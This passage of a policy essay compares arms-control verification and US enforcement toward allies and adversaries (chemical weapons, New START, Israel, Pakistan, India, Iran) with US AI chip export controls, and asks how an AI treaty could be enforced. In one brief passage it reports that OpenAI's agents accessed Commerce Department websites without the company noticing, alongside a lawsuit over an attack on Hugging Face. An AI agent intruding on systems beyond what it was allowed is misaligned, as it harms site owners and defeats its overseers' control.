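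No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the president's power to block one has never been used. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain blamed Russia but asked the OPCW only to analyse samples taken in Britain. A failed inspection would embarrass the accuser, a successful one might expose its intelligence sources, and the accused could retaliate by demanding an inspection of its own. Every state has the same formal right to request an inspection, but that right is of little use when governments are afraid to exercise it, and a small state accusing a large one probably has the most to fear.

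The members have also been patient with Russia and the United States, the two largest owners of chemical weapons, which missed the final destruction deadline of April 2012 and finished in 2017 and 2023. The other members required more reporting but imposed no penalty, over Iran's objection. Syria, by contrast, lost some of its rights and privileges in the organisation (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The cases differed, since Syria had used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, while Russia and the United States were late in destroying declared stocks under supervision. Still, a weaker state that was ten years late might not have expected such patience.

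In April 2002 the OPCW's members dismissed its first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, less than two years after re-electing him unanimously. The United States had accused him of mismanagement and called for his removal. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could have sent inspectors there and weakened the case for war. The following year an administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return. The ruling did not settle Washington's motive. The case does show that a government with enough votes can remove the head of an inspectorate without proving its accusations, which could discourage a successor from confronting that government.

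### Two equals inspecting each other

Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia inspected each other rather than depending on an international inspectorate. Each side could make up to 18 visits a year to the other's bases. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the hosts opened its front end, keeping the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design.

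The United States and Russia had similar arsenals and gave each other the same access under New START, so if one obstructed inspections, the other could do the same. That gave both a reason to cooperate, but the inspections still stopped. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia refused to resume them after a pause during the pandemic, formally halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, but neither could check on site whether the other did.

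In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, but he did not propose restoring inspections. When the treaty expired in February 2026, Trump called for a new one instead of an extension. Neither country now has a legal right to inspect the other's strategic forces, and each relies on satellites and other intelligence.

China and the United States could set up similar mutual inspections for AI, since each has large data centres and secrets it wants to protect. Most other countries could not, because they have no comparable data centres to which they could refuse access.

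### Military exclusions in AI law

Existing AI law leaves out much of what a treaty on dangerous systems would need to cover. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights excludes national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect their national-security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law.

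These exclusions apply equally to every state and have an ordinary legal explanation. EU members, for instance, kept responsibility for national security when they gave the Union its powers. But in a treaty limiting frontier AI, the same exclusion would affect countries unequally. Countries with large military AI programmes could move much of their most advanced work outside the rules, while a country whose only big data centre serves universities and businesses would have to open it to inspectors.

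### Can inspectors check a data centre without learning its secrets?

Protecting secrets is a valid reason to restrict inspections. An inspector who learned how a warhead works could help another state build one, which would defeat the purpose of the NPT. For AI the loss could be even more direct, because someone who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the model itself. The country with the best models has the most to lose, but weaker states also have reason to worry. American intelligence reportedly used UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

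Baker thinks these fears could be reduced to a level that governments accepted in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the two superpowers even disclosed where they based their nuclear weapons. Inspectors could therefore learn where data centres are and count the chips inside, while technical methods protected the data and software. Baker cites Yonadav Shavit's proposal that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would later check that the run described could have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large, unregistered supply.

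Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that IAEA-style verification would fail because AI is essentially software and leaves no equivalent of the tiny traces that reveal nuclear material. This is a strong objection to inspecting finished models, which anyone can copy, but a weaker one to inspecting large training runs, because of the chips and electricity they need. However, Shavit's scheme requires secure hardware that a determined government cannot tamper with, and Baker himself calls for more research before anyone relies on such methods.

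Managed access is most useful for counting chips. A host can switch off screens, cover equipment and choose the route, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and still let inspectors check a random sample of chips against a register. It is much harder to show what those chips computed last month without revealing something about the work. At a military site, even the number of chips may be secret.

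An AI treaty could still limit what an exempt site can do by capping the number of chips there. A training run that takes ten thousand chips a hundred days would take one thousand chips nearly three years. If a treaty let each state keep a small number of chips in closed military facilities, inspectors could verify that number without seeing what the chips were used for. The limit would need revising as chips and training methods improved, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody linked several closed sites together. If a government refused even a count, other states would have to trust that its largest military computers were not breaking the treaty.

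## How the United States treated proliferation by allies and by adversaries

The United States has done more than any other country to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but critics have long accused it of sparing its friends. The accusation has a legal weakness, because Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT and so did not break it by building a bomb, whereas Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran were all members when their secret nuclear work came to light. A fair comparison also has to consider what US law required, what American officials knew, and what they then did. Declassified records show much of this for the friendly states.

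### Israel and the understanding of 1969

In late 1968 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, tried to make the sale of Phantom fighter jets to Israel conditional on its signing the NPT. He failed, and the United States settled for Israel's existing promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, took "introduce" to mean testing or announcing a weapon, while Warnke thought it covered possessing the parts, and each government kept its own interpretation.

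Warnke soon concluded that Israel had in practice become a nuclear power, and in February 1969 he urged the incoming defence secretary to press it hard. *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program is...* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) reproduces his memorandum and documents the debate that followed. The Pentagon and the State Department agreed that Israel should sign the treaty and stop its weapons work, but disagreed about how hard to push. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard warned that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" with it.

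Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, saw that the United States could put pressure on Israel. In July he wrote that the Israelis would not take Washington seriously unless it was "prepared to withhold something they very much need", according to Fox News' *Newly released documents show Nixon White House concerns about Israeli nukes*. But he also thought secrecy might be enough, because "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". President Richard Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage.

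Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September 1969, and no record of the conversation has surfaced in either country. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), later documents suggest that she promised not to test, declare or display a nuclear weapon. The following February, Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the NPT. The White House then ended the annual American visits to Israel's reactor at Dimona. Those inspections had been weak, and members of the 1969 team complained that their government would not support them in asking pertinent questions. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb.

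These documents are good evidence of favouritism in one respect, since Nixon knew of Israel's programme, had leverage, and overruled nearly all his senior advisers. But no American law then required him to punish Israel, and the NPT did not take effect until March 1970. In February 1969 he had also ordered officials not to plan pressure on any country to sign the treaty. He may therefore have been lenient as much because he thought little of the NPT as because he sympathised with Israel.

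Another reason for secrecy was that State Department officials feared in 1975 that an admission would cause serious trouble in the Middle East and among American allies. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) examines this kind of calculation and argues that exposing a violation can make other states less willing to comply. This is a reason to stay silent in public, but a poor one for withholding the facts from Congress, which passed the Symington amendment, a nuclear sanctions law, in 1976.

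### Pakistan and the aid laws

The Symington amendment barred aid to countries outside the NPT that set out to enrich uranium for weapons. President Jimmy Carter suspended aid to Pakistan under it in 1979, after his officials discovered an enrichment plant at Kahuta. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Within weeks, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the United States would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being and strengthen Pakistan, through which American aid would reach the Afghan resistance.

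Ronald Reagan's administration obtained a waiver of the Symington amendment for Pakistan from Congress. In December 1982 Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan of "overwhelming evidence" that Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, was breaking his assurances, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that a government memo of June 1983 cited "unambiguous evidence" of a weapons programme.

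In a September 1984 letter, Reagan asked Pakistan's president, Zia, to keep uranium enrichment at or below 5%, a level suited to power reactors. Kenneth Adelman, head of the US arms control agency, wanted an explicit threat to cut aid. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) shows that Reagan only hinted at one, writing that higher enrichment would have "implications" for the security relationship. By August 1987 American officials were telling Zia that Pakistan's Kahuta plant had enriched uranium above 90%, which is weapons grade.

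Congress had meanwhile passed two more laws, both in 1985. The Pressler amendment allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that it did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would reduce the risk of its acquiring one. Some senators had wanted him to certify that Pakistan was also not developing a device, but the administration's supporters secured the weaker wording. The Solarz amendment required the United States to cut off aid if a recipient government or its agents illegally sought American goods for a bomb.

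In July 1987, customs officers arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani national trying to buy special steel and beryllium, in a case that fitted the Solarz amendment. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) reports that a jury convicted Pervez on 17 December. The same day, Reagan told Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, which allowed military aid to resume. In January 1988 he invoked the Solarz amendment and immediately waived it in the interests of the "common defense and security".

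The Los Angeles Times called the continued aid an apparent violation of the law. A violation is hard to prove from the 1983 memo, because it describes Pakistan pursuing a weapon, and the test under the Pressler amendment was whether Pakistan possessed one. The Solarz waiver was legal too. The evidence of favouritism is how the administration used its discretion. A State Department draft of April 1981 had already proposed a "broader bilateral relationship", including military aid, for friendly states close to building a bomb, and "more negative methods of dissuasion" for states on bad terms with Washington.

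The administration argued that aid gave it influence, and that cutting aid was unlikely to stop the programme. It also pressed other countries to block sensitive exports. But it kept making the same argument about aid while Pakistan broke the 5% limit, and the aid stopped only in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. Pakistan's nuclear work had been advancing for years, but the United States now needed its help less.

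### India in 1974 and 2008

The United States treated India leniently after its first nuclear test in 1974, even though the two countries were not friends. India had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971, and Nixon had sided with Pakistan in its war with India that year. India made the plutonium for the test in a reactor from Canada that used American heavy water. The State Department had warned in 1970 that even a "peaceful" nuclear explosion would be incompatible with the nuclear agreements between the United States and India.

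India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The next day Kissinger (1974), by then secretary of state, cabled that it would be "highly unwise to organize a worldwide reaction", which would antagonise India without any benefit. He told officials to answer questions in a low-key way and volunteer nothing. Canada, by contrast, stopped supplying India with nuclear fuel and equipment. The NSC Under Secretaries Committee, a group of senior American officials, later warned in a paper that a muted response could start a chain reaction that produced perhaps ten more nuclear states.

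American intelligence had not expected India's nuclear test, partly because the White House had given the country's programme little priority. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) contrasts this with Iraq in 2002–03, when White House interest encouraged analysts to pick out raw reports that pointed to banned weapons. So what a government knows about violations depends partly on which countries it chooses to watch.

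The United States and other exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten the rules on nuclear sales, largely in response to India's test. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, which barred most nuclear trade with states that did not place all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. The United States wrote the first draft of the exemption, and the group adopted it by consensus on 6 September, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

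Several members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group wanted nuclear trade to end if India tested again, and the United States resisted. To reach consensus, American officials pressed the holdouts hard, mainly Austria, China and New Zealand, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice made at least two dozen calls in two days, according to *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India*, a news report from the time. Congress then bypassed existing American law to approve a nuclear trade agreement with India quickly, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*.

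In return, India agreed to put its civilian reactors under safeguards and repeated its pledge not to test nuclear weapons. When Pakistan asked for a similar agreement in 2006, President George W. Bush refused, saying that the two countries had different histories. His reason had some merit, because the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network that sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group wrote the exemption for India by name. The exemption would have been easier to defend as a reward for good conduct if the group had listed conditions that any state outside the NPT could meet.

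### Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran

The four adversaries faced much harsher measures, though not uniformly and not always because of their nuclear work. The United States joined the rest of the UN Security Council in condemning Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and favoured Iraq during its war with Iran. American policy hardened after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, with sanctions and inspections following the 1991 war. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons programmes that no longer existed.

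Libya gave up its secret programme in December 2003 after negotiating with the United States and Britain, which eased its isolation in return. In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next year and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Sanctions have been severe, but the United States has not attacked, in large part because North Korea could devastate Seoul in response.

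Critics raise the case of Iran most often, because they can compare it directly with Israel. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted close inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. In March of that year, American intelligence agencies had said Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in 2026.

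After the 2025 strikes on Iran, Swain objected in *The nuclear apartheid* that Israel, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had bombed a member of it with American help, while Israel's own arsenal was not discussed. Supporters of the strikes can answer that Iran had accepted obligations and broken them, whereas Israel had accepted none. They are right about the treaty, and Swain is too generous when he describes Iran as cooperating with it. But the treaty requires inspection, the IAEA's statute lets it report a violator to the Security Council, and neither document authorises bombing. The supporters' answer also implies that a country is safer from punishment if it never joins the treaty.

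In 1969 the United States accepted that Israel had probably built a bomb, as long as Israel did not make it public, but in 2025 it used force against Iran, which its own intelligence agencies had assessed was not building one. Iran's hostility towards the United States and its support for armed groups are serious reasons to fear an Iranian bomb, and could be cited to defend the difference in treatment. But these reasons concern Iran's foreign policy in general, and would apply equally to a hostile state that had broken no nuclear rule.

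### Allies that gave up their programmes

The United States was strict about proliferation even with some of the allies it protected most closely. When South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in the 1970s, American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the security relationship, and South Korea cancelled it in 1976. The United States made Taiwan stop similar work in 1977 and close its research reactor in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist informed the CIA. West Germany, which relied on American troops and the promise of nuclear protection, signed the NPT in 1969 despite strong objections at home.

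Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist, wrote in Asterisk that these arrangements were transactional, since allies had to give up their nuclear ambitions to get protection. The Soviet Union made the same demand of its Warsaw Pact allies.

The historian Francis Gavin argued in 2015 that stopping the spread of the bomb, to friends as well as enemies, was a central aim of American strategy. *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) finds that the United States also tried to stop the supposed exceptions, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, and when it failed, tried to prevent tests and further weapons work. Israel has never openly tested, and Pakistan waited until India had tested in 1998, which fits this account. The 1969 records on Israel fit it less well, because Nixon gave up his strongest means of pressure without using it.

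Dependence helps explain why South Korea and Taiwan gave in. Nicholas Miller found that the more a country depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain from a weapons programme, according to his Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*. In a related article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argued that sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred countries from starting them. Sanctions therefore look less effective than they are, because their record omits the countries that the threat deterred.

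### Which explanation fits

| State and period | Rule in force | What the United States did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1960s | 1954 pledge not to make nuclear weapons on its territory | Offered protection and pressed it to sign the NPT | Signed in 1969 |
| Israel, 1969 | No treaty or aid law | Accepted an undeclared bomb | Undeclared arsenal |
| India, 1974 | Peaceful-use pledges to suppliers | Kept its response low-key | Tested again in 1998 |
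| South Korea, 1975–76 | NPT | Put the security relationship at stake | Cancelled the plant |
| Taiwan, 1977 and 1988 | NPT pledges and US supply terms | Demanded that work stop | Programme ended |
| Pakistan, 1981–90 | US aid laws | Waived or avoided penalties until 1990 | Tested in 1998 |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | NPT and UN resolutions | Sanctions, then invasion | Programme ended before the invasion |
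| North Korea, 1993–2006 | NPT until 2003 | Bargained, then imposed sanctions | Nuclear arsenal |
| Libya, 2003 | NPT | Negotiated | Gave up its programme |
| Iran, 2003–26 | NPT | Sanctions, a deal, then force | War |

Alliance status explains how the United States enforced nonproliferation better than it explains which countries it pressured. The United States warned allies in private and offered them continued protection if they complied, and it used or threatened force only against adversaries. But alliance status does not explain why it pressured South Korea and Taiwan, or why it reacted mildly to India's nuclear test in 1974.

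Leverage explains which allies gave in, but not when Washington chose to press them. Israel badly wanted Phantom jets in 1969, but Nixon did not use them to press it on its nuclear program. Pakistan depended on the United States, but the United States could not easily supply the Afghan resistance without Pakistan.

Treaty membership matches the table more closely, since all four adversaries had joined the NPT and the three states that kept their bombs with American tolerance had not. But the Symington amendment was aimed at countries outside the treaty, so American law did not treat non-members more leniently. The officials who debated Israel's programme in 1969 also did not see its absence from the treaty as a reason to leave it alone, and getting Israel to sign was one of their main aims.

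The charge of a double standard is weaker for Israel and for India's first test, because both cases came before Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s. It is stronger for Pakistan, because the laws were in place by then and officials had the evidence. What the United States stood to lose by acting explains why it attacked Iraq and Iran but not North Korea. It also fits Pakistan, but there the main loss would have been a partner's help, so the United States was in effect sparing Pakistan because it was useful.

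The Arms Control Association's *Israel, India, and Pakistan* offers a simpler explanation, which is that American officials asked whether a country might ever use its weapons against the United States. Israel, India and Pakistan posed no such threat, so opposition to their programmes rarely lasted. This test is understandable as national security policy, but it is a partial way to enforce a common rule, because a bomb that doesn't threaten the United States may still be a great danger to its owner's neighbours.

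The evidence of American favouritism is strongest for Pakistan in the 1980s, India's exemption in 2008, and the use of force against Iran while Israel's arsenal went unchallenged. The broader claim that the United States ignored its friends' nuclear programmes is weak, since South Korea and Taiwan were close partners and still had to stop theirs. For the same reason, Swain's claim that American criteria have nothing to do with law or international norms goes too far.

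### If an ally broke an AI limit

If an American ally carried out a forbidden training run and the alliance mattered most in deciding the response, the United States would settle the matter privately and might help to hide the run. A nuclear test would have revealed Israel's weapons program and ended its bargain with Nixon, but an ally could finish a training run without revealing it, so other governments would need their own evidence.

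If leverage mattered most, the result would depend on when Washington found out about the project. An ally that needed American chips might cancel a planned training run, as South Korea cancelled its plutonium plant. Miller's finding about nuclear programmes already under way suggests that penalties would achieve less once the model existed. Since the 1970s, the United States has also come to rely on Taiwan's chip factories and South Korea's memory chips, so it could not threaten either government as easily as it once did.

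Because treaty membership matters, an ally would have a reason to stay outside the agreement and seek its own exemption from chip suppliers, as India did with nuclear suppliers. Whoever broke the limit first would have an advantage, because governments would not yet have agreed on penalties. And if enforcement depended on what the United States stood to lose by acting, an ally would be safest while the United States needed it for something else, such as a war or hosting large data centres. Pakistan lost its aid once that need had passed, about a decade after Carter's suspension. For an AI model, a penalty ten years late would be close to useless, because the developer could by then have copied and used the model and trained several successors.

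## How AI controls already differ between countries

US export controls on advanced chips are the closest existing example of one state limiting other countries' AI. The US imposed them without a treaty or the agreement of the countries they affect. They help determine who can buy the hardware for a large training run, and their terms vary widely by country.

### How a licence works

A company that wants to ship controlled chips to a country on the US list must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. The bureau consults other agencies, then approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. A chip made in Taiwan may need a licence too, because the law covers chips made abroad with American technology.

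The main test is a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is the chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Licensing decisions depend heavily on the presumption officials start with. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless they find a reason to grant it. In case-by-case review, they have no default. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the bureau that year presumed approval for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and about 20 other countries, and denial for China and the other countries under a US arms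 embargo. Germany and India were on neither list, so most buyers there needed no licence.

This procedure gives foreigners little protection against bias. The exporter makes the application, so the foreign buyer isn't a party to it. American law keeps individual applications confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether similar buyers got similar answers. The government is also exempt from its usual duty to consult the public before export rules take effect.

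### Three tiers, then separate deals

In January 2025, days before President Joe Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exemptions for some. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), buyers in 18 partner countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could import chips without needing authorisation. Countries under arms embargoes could expect licence applications to be refused. The remaining countries each had a national cap on computing power. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the UAE among them.

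Companies in the capped countries could earn a larger allowance by passing a security review. Approved companies from the United States and its favoured partners could build data centres across most of the world. They had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the favoured countries and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside them. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, so it came closer than any other chip control to limiting AI models themselves.

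The tiers did not fully follow US alliances. Poland belongs to NATO and the European Union, as Germany does, but of the two only Germany could import chips freely. The security review was easier to defend because it depended on a buyer's own conduct, but German companies could import chips without passing it.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration said, among other things, that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explained that the older controls stayed in force.

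Trump negotiated with Gulf governments one at a time. In May 2025 he announced a plan for a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A poorer country could meet those requirements but not match the UAE's investment.

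### H200 sales to China

In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The H200 is under the TPP limit, while Nvidia's faster B200 is over it.

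Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders in the United States or take factory capacity from American customers, and its total shipments to China may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. Other conditions bar military use, require the Chinese buyer to screen remote users, and require an independent American laboratory to test the chips. None requires the buyer to check its models for dangerous abilities.

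The change applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The bureau still presumes denial for other embargoed countries, which include Haiti and the Central African Republic, and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. On paper, America's main AI competitor gets an easier review than countries with no prospect of building a frontier model. The embargo list exists for reasons unrelated to AI, and demand for H200s in Haiti is probably low. But China would be an odd place to relax the controls first if their purpose were to prevent dangerous training runs.

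### Overseas data centres

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips while data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop this. A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 750 H200 chips. If each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in a hundred days, roughly a tenth of the estimated total used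 to train GPT-4 (2023). Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, does not need a licence.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It exempts companies with an American parent if their suppliers file monthly reports. If an American-owned and a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia used the same chips and served the same customers, the rule could require only the Malaysian-owned one to get a licence to expand. American prosecutors can reach a US parent more easily, which is a relevant difference. But a Malaysian company that offered the same reports and accepted outside audits would have a fair claim to the same exemption.

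Officials will judge applications from the five countries partly on how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with the bureau, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A government can therefore improve its position through its own efforts, which it could not do under a fixed list of allies. The penalties are less predictable because the Commerce Department has wide discretion over which countries to penalize and how. It may respond to countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower export status.

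The bureau has not been consistent about what the law forbids. It now says that renting computing to Chinese companies in this way has broken its rules since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside the export rules, and that it supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence, but a company that relied on the old advice could still face a penalty for past sales.

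### Pax Silica and the Indian test

Pax Silica is a US-led partnership on the supply of minerals, chips, energy and data centres for AI. At its first summit, in December 2025, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration with the United States, while the UAE and the Netherlands attended without signing, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. The declaration has since reached 26 signatories, and The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, describes it as political and non-binding.

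On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners (Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE) signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed that sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure need protection, called this a "shared endeavor", and resolved to set up working groups. The preamble calls "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" important, but the declaration gives no member a right to chips and sets no penalties. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

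India, which joined Pax Silica on 20 February 2026, is a useful test of whether membership makes chips easier to get. James Görgen, a Brazilian public-policy specialist, argued in CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* that it would. He cited a "concierge service" in which American diplomats would help member countries buy chips, and warned that countries such as Brazil would be left out.

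The licensing rules don't show such a benefit. The United States moved India into a favoured group for export licensing in 2018, and India was not on the 2023 licence list. The Diffusion Rule would have capped its imports, but Trump's officials dropped that rule nine months before India joined the partnership. The November 2026 rule left India off the new list, but it also left off many countries outside the partnership. The concierge service could still help Indian companies find suppliers or get scarce chips sooner, but only delivery records could show whether it does.

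The data-centre rule treats the other signatories very differently from one another. The bureau announced it on the day they signed the declaration.

| Country | Under the January 2025 rule | Signed on 15 November 2026 | National licence requirement after November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Britain, Japan, South Korea | Free access | Yes | No |
| France, Germany | Free access | No | No |
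| India | Capped | Yes | No |
| Israel | Capped | Yes | No, but new limits on its chip designers |
| Singapore | Capped | Yes | Yes, except for US-owned companies |
| Qatar | Capped | Yes | Yes |
| UAE | Capped | Yes | Yes, except for deals among pre-approved entities |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | Capped | No | Yes, except for US-owned companies |
| China | Presumed denial | No | Yes, with case-by-case review for H200-class chips |

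Israel's entry concerns the factories that make chips for other companies. These factories now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the chip's designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized. Singapore signed both declarations but was still added to the list of countries with a high diversion risk. Membership was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for licence-free imports.

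Political loyalty is also a poor explanation for the five new licence requirements. Singapore's inclusion fits the official explanation about diversion better, although the rule could look like a punishment because Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia have joined China's new AI organisation. China's foreign ministry still objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" when VOA reported on the declaration.

### The voluntary accord for American developers

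On 29 September 2026, seven weeks before the data-centre rule, Trump and the heads of leading American AI companies signed an accord at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the excerpt that the White House released encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports. The accord's backers called it "morally binding", but it provides no sanctions.

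A foreign data centre can therefore lose its supply of chips if it rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, while under the accord an American developer can train a model of any size and risks only embarrassment if it skips the audit. The contrast was worse because OpenAI had just confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls. OpenAI had not noticed the intrusions itself.

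Görgen argues that the accord turns the companies' self-regulation into state policy, and that governments of the Global South were absent from the meetings where the decisions were made. Together with his criticism of Pax Silica, this amounts to a complaint that Washington and a few companies decide both who gets advanced chips and how little the leading developers must do in return. He is right that no foreign government can enforce the accord or read the audits. But American developers are still subject to ordinary law, and a legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking statute over the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The export controls also restrict American companies' sales, at a real cost to Nvidia.

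### Security and advantage as open aims

The United States can best answer the charge of a double standard by saying that its chip controls were never meant to be a neutral safety regime. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, argued in 2022 that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, as quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* (2022). The January 2026 rule on the H200 cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the data-centre rule, pairs national security with promoting the worldwide use of American technology.

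A state is not hypocritical if it openly denies its rivals a military and economic advantage while letting its own companies keep it. Most governments restrict some exports for the same reason, and none owes a competitor its best technology. This rebuts the charge that the United States broke a promise, but it also gives other countries no reason to accept the controls as legitimate, since they had no part in making them and the stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead.

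It would be difficult to use these controls to enforce an AI treaty. If the bureau refused chips to a country accused of an illegal training run, that country could plausibly say that the real motive was to hold back a competitor, and outsiders could not use the licence file to judge the claim because it is confidential. The United States would need to keep treaty penalties separate from its ordinary controls, publish the reasons for them, and have someone other than its own officials decide whether a violation had occurred.

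### China by the same standard

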